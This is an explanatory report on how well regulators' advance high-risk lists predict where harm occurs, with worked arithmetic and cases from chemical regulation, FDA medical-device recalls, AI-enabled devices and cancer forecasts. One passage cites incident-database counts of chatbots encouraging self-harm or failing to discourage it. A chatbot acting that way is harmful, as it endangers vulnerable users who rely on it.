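# How accurately advance lists of high-risk applications predict where harm appears

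## What a risk list predicts and how to score it

An advance risk list classifies some products, substances, firms, uses or capabilities as high-risk before harm occurs. Regulators keep such lists in many fields, covering chemicals that could poison a neighbourhood, medical devices that need approval before sale, banks whose failure would spread, and lately certain uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and certain AI models. Listed items carry extra duties, such as tests, permits or inspections, while unlisted ones face lighter rules or none. Regulators who use a list expect serious harm to come mostly, or at least disproportionately, from the items on it. Listed items can cause a disproportionate share of serious harm even if they cause only a small part of the total.

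Regulators list high-risk applications in advance partly because some harms are too severe to address only after they happen. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention* (1994) traces its chemical list to public alarm over a series of accidents. The worst was in Bhopal, India, in 1984, when methyl isocyanate escaped from a plant and killed more than 2,000 people living nearby. In 1990 Congress ordered the agency to list at least 100 substances and named 16 of them itself, including methyl isocyanate. Regulators also use lists to focus their effort where the risk is highest. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that rules for AI get stricter as the risk rises, with few or none for the vast majority of applications, such as spam filters.

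### What a listing claims

Calling a product high-risk may mean that it is more likely than others to cause harm, that the harm would be worse, or both. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Martin Ebers, starts from the first sense, in which risk is the likelihood that a source of hazard turns into actual harm. The EU's AI Act uses both senses, and its definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Congress asked for substances that could kill or injure if accidentally released. That criterion is mainly about severity, although EPA partly accounted for probability by also weighing how readily a substance evaporates, how much of it industry makes and how often it had already caused accidents.

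Some lists grade only the strength of the evidence that something *can* cause harm, as the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) does for agents that may cause cancer. IARC's *Preamble* (2019) distinguishes this "hazard" from "risk", the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure, and IARC identifies hazards even where the risk looks low in some settings. Two agents with equally strong evidence may therefore cause very different amounts of cancer, and it would be unfair to count that against the list.

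Lists also differ in whether they classify things by their properties or by their intended use. EPA lists substances by inherent properties, such as the dose that kills half the test animals, so anyone with a laboratory can check whether a substance qualifies. Other regulators use intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, which is intended to cut tissue. A label that adds "for making incisions in the cornea" gives it a narrower intended use, which also helps determine its class. EU legislators classify most AI systems by intended use too. Under *Recital 52 Classification and regulation of high-risk AI systems*, a stand-alone system is high-risk if its intended purpose poses a high risk of harm and people use it in one of several predefined areas. The provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents define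 the intended purpose, so a system can do harm in a use that its provider never declared.

A third option is to list AI models by capability, meaning what they can do regardless of what people use them for. The European Commission's published definitions include "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under that wording, a model can drop out of the category without changing, because other developers have built better ones. Anyone who scores such a list later therefore has to know which models were on it when the harm occurred.

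### The scoring table

Every item falls into one of four cells: listed or unlisted, harmed or unharmed. The table fills them in for an invented market of 10,000 products. The regulator has listed 100 of them, and 5% of those cause harm; of the 9,900 unlisted products, 0.5% do. (The half product is an expected value.)

| | Caused harm | Caused no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | a = 5 | b = 95 | 100 |
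| Unlisted | c = 49.5 | d = 9,850.5 | 9,900 |
| Total | 54.5 | 9,945.5 | 10,000 |

Three scores come out of it:

- Coverage = a / (a + c), the share of all observed harm that fell on listed items. Statisticians call it sensitivity or recall, a word better kept for product recalls in this field.
- Precision = a / (a + b), the share of listed items that were later involved in harm.
- Relative rate = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)], the harm rate among listed items divided by the rate among unlisted ones.

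A listed product is ten times as likely to cause harm as an unlisted one, so by that measure the regulator in the example has picked well. Precision is 5%. But coverage is only about 9% (5 / 54.5). The other 91% of the harm came from products that were not on the list when it happened, and counts as misses.

Sheer numbers produce this result. If a regulator lists a share *p* of all items, and the relative rate is *R*, then

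coverage = *pR* / (*pR* + 1 − *p*).

A list of 1% of products would need a relative rate of 99 to cover half the harm, which in this market means that nearly half of the listed products would do damage. Lengthening the list is easier. A list of 10% of products with a relative rate of 10 would cover 53%, but regulators can seldom keep the rate that high as they lengthen the list, because the products added later are usually less dangerous than the first.

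The calculation so far counts every harm equally. Suppose the regulator chose products for the list by how severe their harms could be, and each harm from a listed product is a hundred times as bad as one from an unlisted product. Listed products then account for 500 of the 549.5 units of harm, or 91% of the damage, even though they account for only 9% of the events. A low score based on event counts is therefore weak evidence against a list made with catastrophes in mind.

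### Rose's prevention paradox

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this arithmetic famous in medicine with *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985). In his best example, the risk of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, from 0.7 per 1,000 births for women under 30 to 34.6 per 1,000 for women of 45 and over. But women under 30 had 78% of all babies and 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome. A risk list of mothers aged 40 or over would mark 1% of births, have a relative rate of about 15 and cover 13% of cases, which is close to the invented market above. Rose concluded that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk.

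He used the phrase "prevention paradox" for a consequence for policy, that a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person who takes part. Later writers, including Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024) in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, often use it for the distribution of cases itself. They applied other researchers' dementia risk scores to about 30,000 people in Norfolk, England, who had joined a health study from 1993 onwards, and checked who developed dementia over 29 years. The people in roughly the top tenth of risk accounted for at most 16% of the cases. Precision was at most 235 per 1,000, compared with 125 per 1,000 in the whole cohort.

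Walsh and colleagues also tried looser cut-offs, which show why coverage alone is a poor score. At one published threshold, 68.5% of the cohort counted as high-risk. That group included 86% of the cases, but precision fell to 157 per 1,000, not much better than picking people at random. A regulator could reach 100% coverage by listing every application, but the list wouldn't distinguish the risky ones from the rest.

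The listing criteria can be right even when coverage is poor. *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification* points out that high blood pressure and "bad" cholesterol cause coronary disease, but both are poor predictors of who will get it.

The paradox applies only when danger rises gradually across a large population, and some dangers are far more concentrated. Marmot, in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper, cites a study of British civil servants in which 95% of lung cancer deaths occurred in smokers, even though most smokers do not die of lung cancer. A list of smokers would have low precision but very high coverage. When many cases arise inside the high-risk group, targeting that group can be the more efficient policy, as *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes. A regulator who writes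 a list before any harm has occurred generally cannot know whether the danger is concentrated or spread gradually across the population.

### Why the cells are hard to fill

You can calculate coverage from the harms alone, cells a and c. For precision and relative rate, you also need the items that caused no harm, which hardly anyone records. This is the problem of missing denominators. You can't turn a count of harms into a rate without the number of items, or the amount of use, in which harm could have occurred. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that a raw count of AI incidents combines how dangerous the systems are, how widely people use them and how readily anyone reports trouble. Even coverage is hard to interpret without a denominator. Coverage of 9% is about nine times what chance would give if the regulator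 listed 1% of products, but worse than chance if it listed a fifth of them.

Self-driving cars are a rare exception because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and it has records of the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could therefore use them as a benchmark. For deepfakes, which are faked images or recordings of real people, the paper had to estimate exposure from the number of users who had bookmarked the main deepfake programs on a code-sharing site. The count of harms can be uncertain too. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that these represented 2 harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, because one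 entry can cover many cases.

Detection bias distorts the record of harms. Public AI incident databases rely on news reports, almost all in English, and journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than occurrence. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce a reportable event. A list of acute dangers will therefore look more accurate than it is when scored against these records.

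The list can also cause the bias, because listed items often come with a duty to report. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU AI Act places this duty on those who provide or deploy high-risk systems. Suppose that in the invented market the authorities hear of every harm from a listed product but only one in five from the rest. They would record 5 harms from listed products and about 10 from the others, and compute a coverage of 34% instead of 9% and a relative rate of 50 instead of 10. *Testing paradox may explain increased observed prevalence of bacterial STIs* models a similar effect in people who take a drug that prevents HIV and therefore get frequent tests for other infections. Recorded infections can rise while true infections fall. The share of tests that come back positive avoids this problem, but computing it requires the total number of tests, including the negative ones.

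Listing has the opposite effect, because extra rules that work prevent harm that would have shown the list was right. If the rules stopped nine in ten of the harms that the 100 listed products would otherwise have caused, those products would have done harm 50 times without the rules, and coverage would have been about 50%. An observer instead sees 5 harms and coverage of 9%. Perfect rules would reduce the coverage of even an excellent list to zero, as long as some unlisted product still did harm. Rules can also push buyers towards unlisted substitutes, which moves harm into cell c. If the rules prevented harm, the 95 harmless listed products in the table are not all false alarms. A false alarm is a listed item that would have caused no serious harm even without the extra rules, and a table of outcomes can't show which items those are.

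Some severe harms are so rare that a decade without one neither supports nor refutes a listing. If a regulator expects one catastrophe per 10,000 product-years, 100 listed products observed for ten years (1,000 product-years) have about a 90% chance of producing none, even if the estimate is exactly right. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero events in 1,000 product-years are also compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 1,000, thirty times the regulator's estimate.

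### Which designs deal with which obstacle

Researchers who compare lists with later harm have used six broad designs, each better at some of these problems than at others.

| Design | What researchers do | Obstacles it can deal with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Follow all the items on a regulator's files, listed and unlisted | Missing denominators | Closer watch on listed items; effect of listing |
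| Blind prediction | Classify items without seeing the test results, then compare | Missing denominators, detection bias, effect of listing | A test result stands in for real harm |
| Accident file | Collect serious accidents over many years and check whether the cause was on the list | Rare severe harms; some detection bias, since big accidents are hard to hide | No denominator |
| Statistical comparison | Compare harm rates across risk classes, adjusting for other differences | Missing denominators; effect of listing, if similar items escaped the rules | Too few events when harm is rare |
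| Case history | Reconstruct how one product came to be classified, did harm and changed class | Rare severe harms; effect of listing, in part | No rates; a choice of products that went wrong |
| Incident database | Sort public reports by whether the list covered the cause | Detection bias from reporting duties, since the press also covers unlisted uses | No denominator; the biases of the press |

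The dementia study was well designed. Walsh and colleagues included everyone in the denominator, healthy or not, and found the cases in health records that did not depend on the scores. They also calculated the scores retrospectively, so no doctor could have treated a participant differently because of them. Regulators' lists seldom allow this, because the rules usually take effect together with the list. The closest alternatives are to make a prediction that nobody acts on until the results are in, or to apply the list to a period before the rules took effect. The second test is fair only if the criteria were not based on accidents from that period. EPA counted accident history among its criteria, so testing its list against those same accidents would make the list look more accurate than it is.

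Researchers can calculate coverage from accident files and incident databases, but little else. Coverage is still useful, particularly if they can find out separately what share of products or uses the regulator had listed, because the coverage formula then also gives the relative rate. No study design gives a usable rate for the rarest harms. An accident file may contain only one disaster like Bhopal. A case history can explain how it happened and whether the substance was on anyone's list at the time, but the likelihood of another remains a matter of judgement.

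## Medical devices: recalls counted by risk class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes records of the devices it allows onto the market and of those that manufacturers later recall. Researchers can match the two sets of records and fill in all four cells of the scoring table, including the cells for devices that were never recalled. They still disagreed for a decade about whether the class marked as riskiest was in fact the riskiest, mostly because they divided the number of recalls by different totals or did not divide it at all.

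### Device classes and recall classes

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk: Class I (minimal), such as tongue depressors; Class II (moderate), such as powered wheelchairs; and Class III (high), such as implantable pacemakers (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*). Class III serves here as the advance list of high-risk devices. Its legal definition, quoted in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, covers devices that support life, implanted devices and devices that could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

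A device's class largely determines how it reaches the market. A Class III device needs premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must use a clinical trial to show a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A Class II device usually needs only 510(k) clearance, for which the manufacturer must show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, known as the predicate. Laboratory tests and a description are often enough to show this. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) points out that the predicate may even be under the most serious kind of recall. Most Class I devices need no review.

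A device's risk class doesn't always match its review route. In *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, the cardiologist William Maisel (2011) analysed 48,402 clearances made through 510(k), the lighter route, from 1996 to 2009. Just under 2% were for Class III devices, and nearly a quarter were for implants.

Recalls also have classes, but they are numbered in the opposite order from device classes. Class I is the most serious and means there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, gives the example of heart pumps with catheters that pierced the wall of the heart. A Class II recall covers reversible harm or a remote chance of serious harm, and a Class III recall covers faults unlikely to hurt anyone, such as a wrong expiry date. Of the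 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 350 (9%) were Class I. A recall doesn't always remove the device from use, since the manufacturer may only have to repair it or correct its software.

### The dispute over counting

Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, looked at 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could cause serious health problems or death. Only 21 (19%) involved devices with premarket approval, while 80 (71%) involved 510(k) devices and 8 (7%) devices exempt from review. They concluded that the FDA needed to reform its review process.

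Thirteen of the 80 were Class III devices, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, so they were in fact on the list. Zuckerman (2011, *Written Statement of Diana Zuckerman, PhD*) told a Senate committee that GAO had criticised the FDA over such devices two years earlier, because the law required the agency either to move them to a lower class or to demand premarket approval. Scoring the list by class instead of by route raises coverage from 19% to 30%.

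The best-known critic of the study was Ralph Hall, a law professor who testified at the same hearing. He disclosed that he advised a coalition with an interest in the 510(k) process and ran a small device company; a private foundation had paid for his research. In *Written Statement*, Hall (2011) pointed out that the FDA received about 3,500 510(k) submissions a year and 20 to 40 applications for premarket approval. You would therefore expect more recalls of 510(k) devices even if each one was much safer. He divided 89 Class I recalls by 19,873 submissions and got 0.45%.

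Others got different rates for the same group of devices. Barbella (2010) reported that Battelle, a research institute working for the device makers' trade association AdvaMed, found 77 Class I recalls among about 47,000 cleared devices, or 0.16%. FDAnews' *Analysis Counters 510(k) vs. PMA Recall Comparison* (2011) gave 80 out of 16,522, or 0.48%. Zuckerman objected that Hall had counted submissions, some of which the FDA never cleared, and that manufacturers never sold some of the cleared devices in the US. Battelle had divided five and a half years of recalls by more than a decade of clearances. Hall's and Battelle's methods both made the denominator too large and the rate too low.

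Even with these rates corrected, you would need the rate for approved devices to settle the argument. Hall put that below 0.5% as well, but he included supplements, which are applications to change a device that already has approval. He found 16 Class I recalls of approved devices in five years. There were 20 to 40 original applications a year, or 100 to 200 over five years, which gives a rate of 8% to 16%. That is at least 18 times the rate he calculated for 510(k) devices. The estimate is rough, since some of those recalls would have involved older devices, but it suggests that the FDA had picked out the riskier products.

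### Following each device from its first day on the market

Ten years later, Dubin and colleagues did the calculation properly. They downloaded FDA records of every device first cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017 and followed each one to the end of 2019, giving them 2 to 12 years of data per device. They expected devices cleared through 510(k) to have a higher risk of recall than approved devices, but found the opposite.

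| | Class I recall | No Class I recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval (listed) | 16 | 294 | 310 |
| 510(k) clearance (unlisted) | 216 | 28,030 | 28,246 |
| Total | 232 | 28,324 | 28,556 |

Precision was 5.2% (16 of 310), compared with a recall rate of 0.8% among the unlisted devices, so listed devices were about 7 times as likely to be recalled. Dubin and colleagues also calculated a hazard ratio of 7.3 (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), which compares how quickly the two groups reach their first Class I recall and so allows for different lengths of time on the market. Coverage was only 7% (16 of 232).

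As Hall argued, a count of recalls couldn't show that 510(k) devices were more dangerous, and per device they were much safer. But most of the serious trouble did come from devices that the FDA had not put through its strictest review, as Zuckerman said. The list contained only 1.1% of the devices, so to account for half of the Class I recalls, listed devices would have needed about 91 times the recall rate of other devices. At that rate, more than a third of all approved devices would have had a Class I recall.

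The list predicted serious recalls better than recalls in general, for which the hazard ratio was only 2.7. You would hope for this from a list based partly on severity, but the result is partly circular because the FDA also considers how badly a fault could hurt someone when it classifies a recall. A fault in a pacemaker can kill where the same fault in a wheelchair would not.

Coverage also depends on which recalls a researcher counts:

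| Source | What it counted | With premarket approval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen | 113 recalls, 2005–2009 | 21 | 19% |
| Hall | 118 recalls, 2005–2009 | 16 | 14% |
| American College of Cardiology | 157 recalled cardiovascular devices, 2013–2022 | 45 | 29% |
| Dubin and colleagues | 232 recalled devices, new to the market in 2008–2017 | 16 | 7% |

The cardiovascular figure comes from the American College of Cardiology's *Class I Recalls of Cardiovascular Devices* (2024). It is higher partly because about 3% of the cardiovascular devices in Dubin's data had premarket approval and so were on the high-risk list, nearly three times the share for all devices. The first three counts also include recalls of devices that had been on sale for many years, which Dubin and colleagues left out. In all four counts, devices with premarket approval account for less than a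 third of the serious recalls.

Zuckerman's second argument doesn't depend on any denominator. If the FDA decides at the time of a recall that a device can kill when it fails, Zuckerman argued, it should have treated the device as high-risk from the start. A defibrillator that doesn't work and a blood sugar test that gives the wrong reading are predictable failures. Hall replied that nobody would call a tongue depressor a high-risk device, but if deadly bacteria contaminate a batch, the recall will rightly be Class I.

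Hall sorted the 95 Class I recalls of 510(k) devices by cause. Of these, 43 involved something that a review before sale could at least in theory have caught, such as a design fault. Another 46 involved problems that arose later, mostly in manufacturing, and the other six were cases such as counterfeits. A list of risky designs could not have predicted a contaminated batch, but it could have included more of the designs that were dangerous if they failed.

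### What counts as one device

The relative rate of 7 depends on how Dubin and colleagues counted supplements. They counted each original approval as one device, however often the manufacturer changed it afterwards. This followed the FDA, which treats supplements as modifications and files any recall under the original approval, even when a later change caused the fault. An earlier study by Somberg and colleagues reported nearly 6,000 approved devices in nine years, and Dubin's team suspects that this count included supplements. Somberg's study put the chance of a Class I recall at 0.45% for approved devices and concluded that 510(k) devices were twice as likely to have one.

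Counting supplements as separate devices can reverse which group has the higher recall rate, because approved devices have so many supplements. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* followed 373 approved devices and found 10,766 supplements, about 29 each. At that ratio, counting every supplement in Dubin's data as a separate device would lower the Class I recall rate among approved devices from 5.2% to about 0.17%, less than a quarter of the rate for 510(k) devices.

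Counting each supplement as a new device would go too far, since many supplements only change a label or add a use. But Dubin's method, which counts only original approvals, raises the relative recall rate of approved devices. A significant change to a 510(k) device requires a new clearance, which counts as a new device, so the method compares whole families of approved devices with single versions of cleared ones. The follow-up study also found more recalls among devices with more supplements, so some of the risk probably comes from the changes. The original approval still seems the better unit for scoring the list, because a supplement doesn't take a device out of Class III. The figure of 7 describes the risk of a product line over its life, and the risk of any one version may be much closer to that of a 510(k) device.

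### Shorter and longer lists

A regulator could also choose a different cutoff for high risk. Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs within the high-risk class in *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices*. They checked 193 devices for treating patients, all given premarket approval from 2014 to 2023, for recalls up to July 2025. Craven (2026) reports in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical devices* that 68 of them (35.2%) had a serious recall and 20 (10.4%) had at least one Class I recall.

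Most of what the FDA knew before approval didn't predict which devices would have a Class I recall. The clearest exception was whether the device supported or sustained life. Of the 60 devices that did, 14 (23.3%) had a Class I recall, compared with 6 of the other 133 (4.5%). Life-supporting devices were therefore about five times as likely to have one, and a list of only those devices would have covered 70% of the Class I recalls in the group. Class I recalls were also more common among cardiovascular devices (16.2% against 4.3%) and devices that manufacturers had tested without a comparison group.

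Mooghali and colleagues conclude that evaluation before sale has limited power to predict safety afterwards. The timing of the recalls is good evidence for this, since half came more than 2.6 years after approval, while the main trials typically followed patients for six to nine months. The many features that showed no association are weaker evidence, because with only 20 Class I recalls, the study could easily have missed a moderately strong predictor.

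The FDA's records can also be used to test a longer list. Dubin and colleagues broke their figures down by medical specialty. Anaesthesia, cardiovascular and general hospital devices (the last of which include infusion pumps) made up 27% of all devices but 156 of the 232 with a Class I recall. A list of everything in those three specialties would have had a coverage of 67% and a relative rate of about 5.5, not much below the actual list's relative rate. In anaesthesia, 3.4% of cleared devices had a Class I recall, not far below the 5.2% for approved devices in general.

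Choosing the fields after seeing the recalls makes such a list look better than it would have been in practice. GAO's count provides a partial check. The same three fields had 75% of the Class I recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, almost all of which came after Dubin's data end. The pattern was stable enough for a regulator to have used it, but the list's precision would have been 2%. If the FDA had required premarket approval for the whole list, about 25 times as many devices would have needed clinical trials.

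A better list would probably name particular products. Hall found that two types, automatic defibrillators and infusion pumps, accounted for 28% of all Class I recalls from 2005 to 2009. Recall rates vary by product type even within plastic surgery. In *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway*, Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found that the share of 510(k) devices with any recall ranged from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6% for implants, although the study included only 41 implants.

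### Closer surveillance and the effect of approval

Some of the difference between the classes may come from how closely each is monitored. The FDA often requires manufacturers to keep studying approved devices after they go on sale. According to Zuckerman, it doesn't make 510(k) clearance conditional on such studies. Healio (2024) reported that among the cardiovascular devices with Class I recalls, about half of those with premarket approval had a required study, while none of the 510(k) devices had required surveillance.

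Mooghali and colleagues found that 40.0% of the approved devices with a required study had a serious recall, compared with 22.6% of those without. The studies may have uncovered faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or the FDA may have required studies of devices it correctly judged to be riskier. The data don't show which explanation is right. If the studies did uncover more faults, the true relative rate is lower than 7, because the same faults in 510(k) devices would more often go unrecorded.

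Approval, by contrast, should lower the recall rate, because clinical trials should stop some dangerous devices from reaching patients. The 5.2% is therefore the rate after screening, and nobody knows what it would have been without the trials. Class III devices cleared through the 510(k) route give some indication, since they were classified as high-risk but skipped the stricter review. In Maisel's data, they made up 5.6% of the clearances with a recall and 1.7% of those without. These figures imply that about 19% of them had a recall of some kind, about three times the 6% rate for other 510(k) devices.

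Dubin's hazard ratio for recalls of any class was 2.7, so high-risk devices had almost the same relative rate with the stricter review as without it. You would expect a bigger gap if the trials had prevented a large share of the recalls. The comparison is loose because the two studies cover different years and products, and closer surveillance of approved devices could hide a real benefit. Still, it suggests that the FDA's classification identifies riskier devices regardless of the review that follows.

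### Recalls as a measure of injury

A company or regulator can decide to recall a device that has injured no one. Maisel notes that a company may recall a device when the chance of a malfunction or injury is below 1%. In GAO's data, the manufacturer identified the fault in 96% of recalls, and the FDA hasn't ordered a recall since 1992. A careful company may therefore have more recalls than a careless one with equally faulty products.

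Devices can also do a lot of harm without a Class I recall. The FDA rated the recall of a DePuy metal hip implant as only Class II, but Dubin and colleagues judge that the implant did far more damage to public health than a surgical stapler cleared the same year, whose recall was Class I. Zuckerman counted 158 recalls of hip, knee and ankle implants from 2005 to 2009 that don't appear in any of the early studies because none was Class I. Bayer's sterilisation implant Essure raised major safety concerns and left the market without a formal recall.

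Counting reported deaths and injuries instead of recalls gives a different result. Maisel found that recalled devices accounted for only 30% of the deaths and 34% of the injuries reported for 510(k) devices, so most of the reported harm involved devices that had not been recalled. But a report doesn't prove that the device caused the harm, many doctors never file one, and widely used devices generate more reports than rarely used ones. The reports also can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because the FDA doesn't know how many patients use each device.

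The recall studies also leave out the number of patients. Dubin and colleagues give a pacemaker in thousands of patients the same weight as a device that hardly anyone bought. The 113 recalls in Zuckerman's study covered 112.6 million products, and a single recall of glucose test strips in 2010 covered 359 million. The coverage of the high-risk class could be far lower than 7% if products were counted instead of recalls, or higher if recalls were weighted by deaths, but no study has the data to calculate either figure.

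### AI-enabled devices

The FDA has authorised more than 900 devices that use artificial intelligence, most for reading medical images. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, so too few are in the high-risk class to account for many of their recalls.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 of these devices with recall records. Sixty (6.3%) had a recall of any class, many of them more than one, for a total of 182 recalls. The recalls tended to come early. After one year, 3.4% of the devices had been recalled, about twice the 1.6% that Maisel found for 510(k) devices in general. After five years the rates were similar, at 8.2% and 7.4%. Maisel's devices date from 2003 to 2009, so changes in the recall system could explain part of the difference.

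Lee's team also looked for features that a regulator could have used to predict the recalls. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The researchers suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too soon. A simpler possibility is that larger companies sell more units and so hear about more faults.

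*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which had a recall. In the raw figures, devices with a clinical study again had recalls less often, at 2.6%, compared with 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose documents didn't say. A list of every AI device with no reported clinical study would have included 44% of the devices and covered 70% of the recalls, with listed devices having recalls at about three times the rate of the others.

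Most of that advantage disappears when the model includes other features. Missing information about clinical studies then raised the hazard of a recall by a factor of 1.39, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect. Ren and colleagues still treat it as a main finding because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher. Their strongest result was that 12.1% of devices combining software with a physical machine had a recall, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software. Hardware still raised the hazard by a factor of 4.45 after adjustment, so many of the recalls may have had little to do with the AI. A list of AI devices with hardware would have had nearly the same coverage as the list of those without a clinical study and about twice the relative rate, while being shorter.

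*PROACTIVE-AI* describes a program that scores each AI device's recall risk when the device is cleared. The number of patients in clinical trials was the most influential feature in its model. The developers built the program on Lee's data, so this result adds little support for Lee's finding, although they present it as independent support. The scores still need to be tested on recalls of devices outside that dataset.

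## Chemicals: predictions of toxicity checked against laboratory tests

High-risk devices get closer monitoring than others, which makes their recall rates hard to interpret. Toxicologists avoid this problem by publishing predictions of which chemicals are dangerous while the laboratory tests are still running, then comparing the predictions with the results. Nobody acts on the predictions in the meantime, and laboratories test a chemical in much the same way whether or not anyone expects it to be harmful.

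### How a regulator predicts toxicity

A company that wants to make a new chemical in the US must notify EPA first, but the notice often contains little or no toxicity data. EPA can't simply wait for more data. In the report on a joint project with the European Commission, EPA (1993) explained that its powers over new chemicals lapse if it hasn't ordered tests or controls before manufacture begins. It must then use its powers over existing chemicals, which put a much heavier burden on the government.

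EPA's Structure Activity Team works mainly from a chemical's molecular structure. The team looks for analogues, which are structurally similar chemicals that have already been tested. It also checks for "structural alerts", parts of a molecule that tend to cause a particular kind of harm, for example by reacting with DNA. Then it estimates physical properties. How a substance divides between water and an oily solvent helps to show whether the body will absorb it, and its vapour pressure helps to show whether workers will breathe it in. The team rates its concern from low to high, and chemicals that may pose a significant risk get a fuller assessment.

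Chemists call a link between a chemical's structure and its toxicity a structure-activity relationship. A quantitative one, or QSAR, is an equation fitted to data from tested chemicals. The Danish EPA (2001) used QSAR models to draw up an advisory list of dangerous substances, which manufacturers and importers could consult when classifying their products. The Environmental Defense Fund (2022), an American campaign group, worries that the US EPA will rely on modelled toxicity instead of using its power to demand real data.

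### The cancer forecasts of the 1990s

The standard test for whether a chemical causes cancer takes two years. According to *Data Mining in the U.S. National Toxicology Program (NTP) Database*, laboratories give the chemical to rats and mice at three doses, using 50 males and 50 females of each species per dose and the same number as unexposed controls. That makes 800 animals per chemical. *Genomic Models of Short-Term Exposure Accurately Predict Long-Term Chemical Carcinogenicity* (Gusenleitner, Auerbach and colleagues, 2014) reports that laboratories had tested fewer than 2% of the chemicals on the market, partly because of the cost.

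In 1990 Tennant, Ashby and colleagues published predictions for 44 chemicals that the US National Toxicology Program was still testing. They wanted a fair trial because forecasters in earlier exercises might have known the results, and they invited others to make predictions too. Their own method combined structural alerts, the Ames test (a quick test for mutations in bacteria) and shorter toxicity studies in rodents, and it required a good deal of expert judgement.

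Cox's *Causal Mechanisms and Classification Trees for Predicting Chemical Carcinogens* compares predictions by Tennant and Ashby's group with the results of rodent tests. The group had marked 28 chemicals as carcinogens and 16 as safe. In the tests, 20 of the 28 and 3 of the 16 caused cancer. That gives a precision of 71%, a coverage of 87% and a relative rate of about 4. Overall, the group was right about 75% of the chemicals, compared with 52% for calling all 44 carcinogenic.

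The 75% score understates the group's accuracy because Cox counted nine of the 44 chemicals as negative when their test results were equivocal. Those nine account for five of the group's eight false alarms. Without them, the group was right about 29 of 35 chemicals (83%), and the trivial rule would have scored 66%.

Most of the other methods did much worse. Srinivasan, King and colleagues (1997), in *The Predictive Toxicology Evaluation Challenge*, scored ten of them on 39 organic chemicals from the same exercise:

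| Method | Main basis | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tennant and Ashby | Chemists' judgement, structure, short tests in bacteria and rodents | 77% |
| RASH | Strength of the chemical's effects in short tests | 72% |
| TIPT | Machine learning on the kind of data Tennant and Ashby used | 67% |
| Progol | Machine learning on structure and the Ames test | 64% |
| Bakale | One measured chemical property, reactivity | 63% |
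| Benigni | Structural alerts combined with reactivity | 62% |
| *Call everything carcinogenic* | *Nothing* | *56%* |
| DEREK | Rules written by expert chemists | 57% |
| TOPKAT | Statistics on structure | 54% |
| CASE | Statistics on structure | 54% |
| COMPACT | Computer model of the molecule's shape and electrons | 54% |

Three methods scored below the trivial rule, and DEREK scored barely above it. A score from 39 chemicals has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so only Tennant and Ashby's method clearly beat the rule, though perhaps RASH did too. These two and TIPT were the only methods that could use short-term tests on rodents. The best predictions therefore came from people who already had some biological data on the chemical. Regulators often lack such data for a new molecule.

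Expert judgement alone wasn't enough either. Cox scored two experts whose methods were unpublished, Weisburger and Lijinsky, on all 44 chemicals. Weisburger correctly predicted about 68% and Lijinsky about 55%, which was one chemical more than the trivial rule got right. Cox then combined five sets of predictions, choosing the combination after the results were known, but it got only one more chemical right than Tennant and Ashby's method.

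Cox explains that carcinogens are hard to predict because they cause cancer in different ways. Some damage DNA directly. These often share structural features, and the strong ones tend to cause cancer in several species and organs. Others make cells multiply, through many different mechanisms. Diesel exhaust, for example, gives rats lung cancer at high doses because soot repeatedly scrapes the lung tissue, an effect that would be hard to predict from a molecule's structure. A program that learns from both groups at once has trouble finding patterns that would work well for the first group alone.

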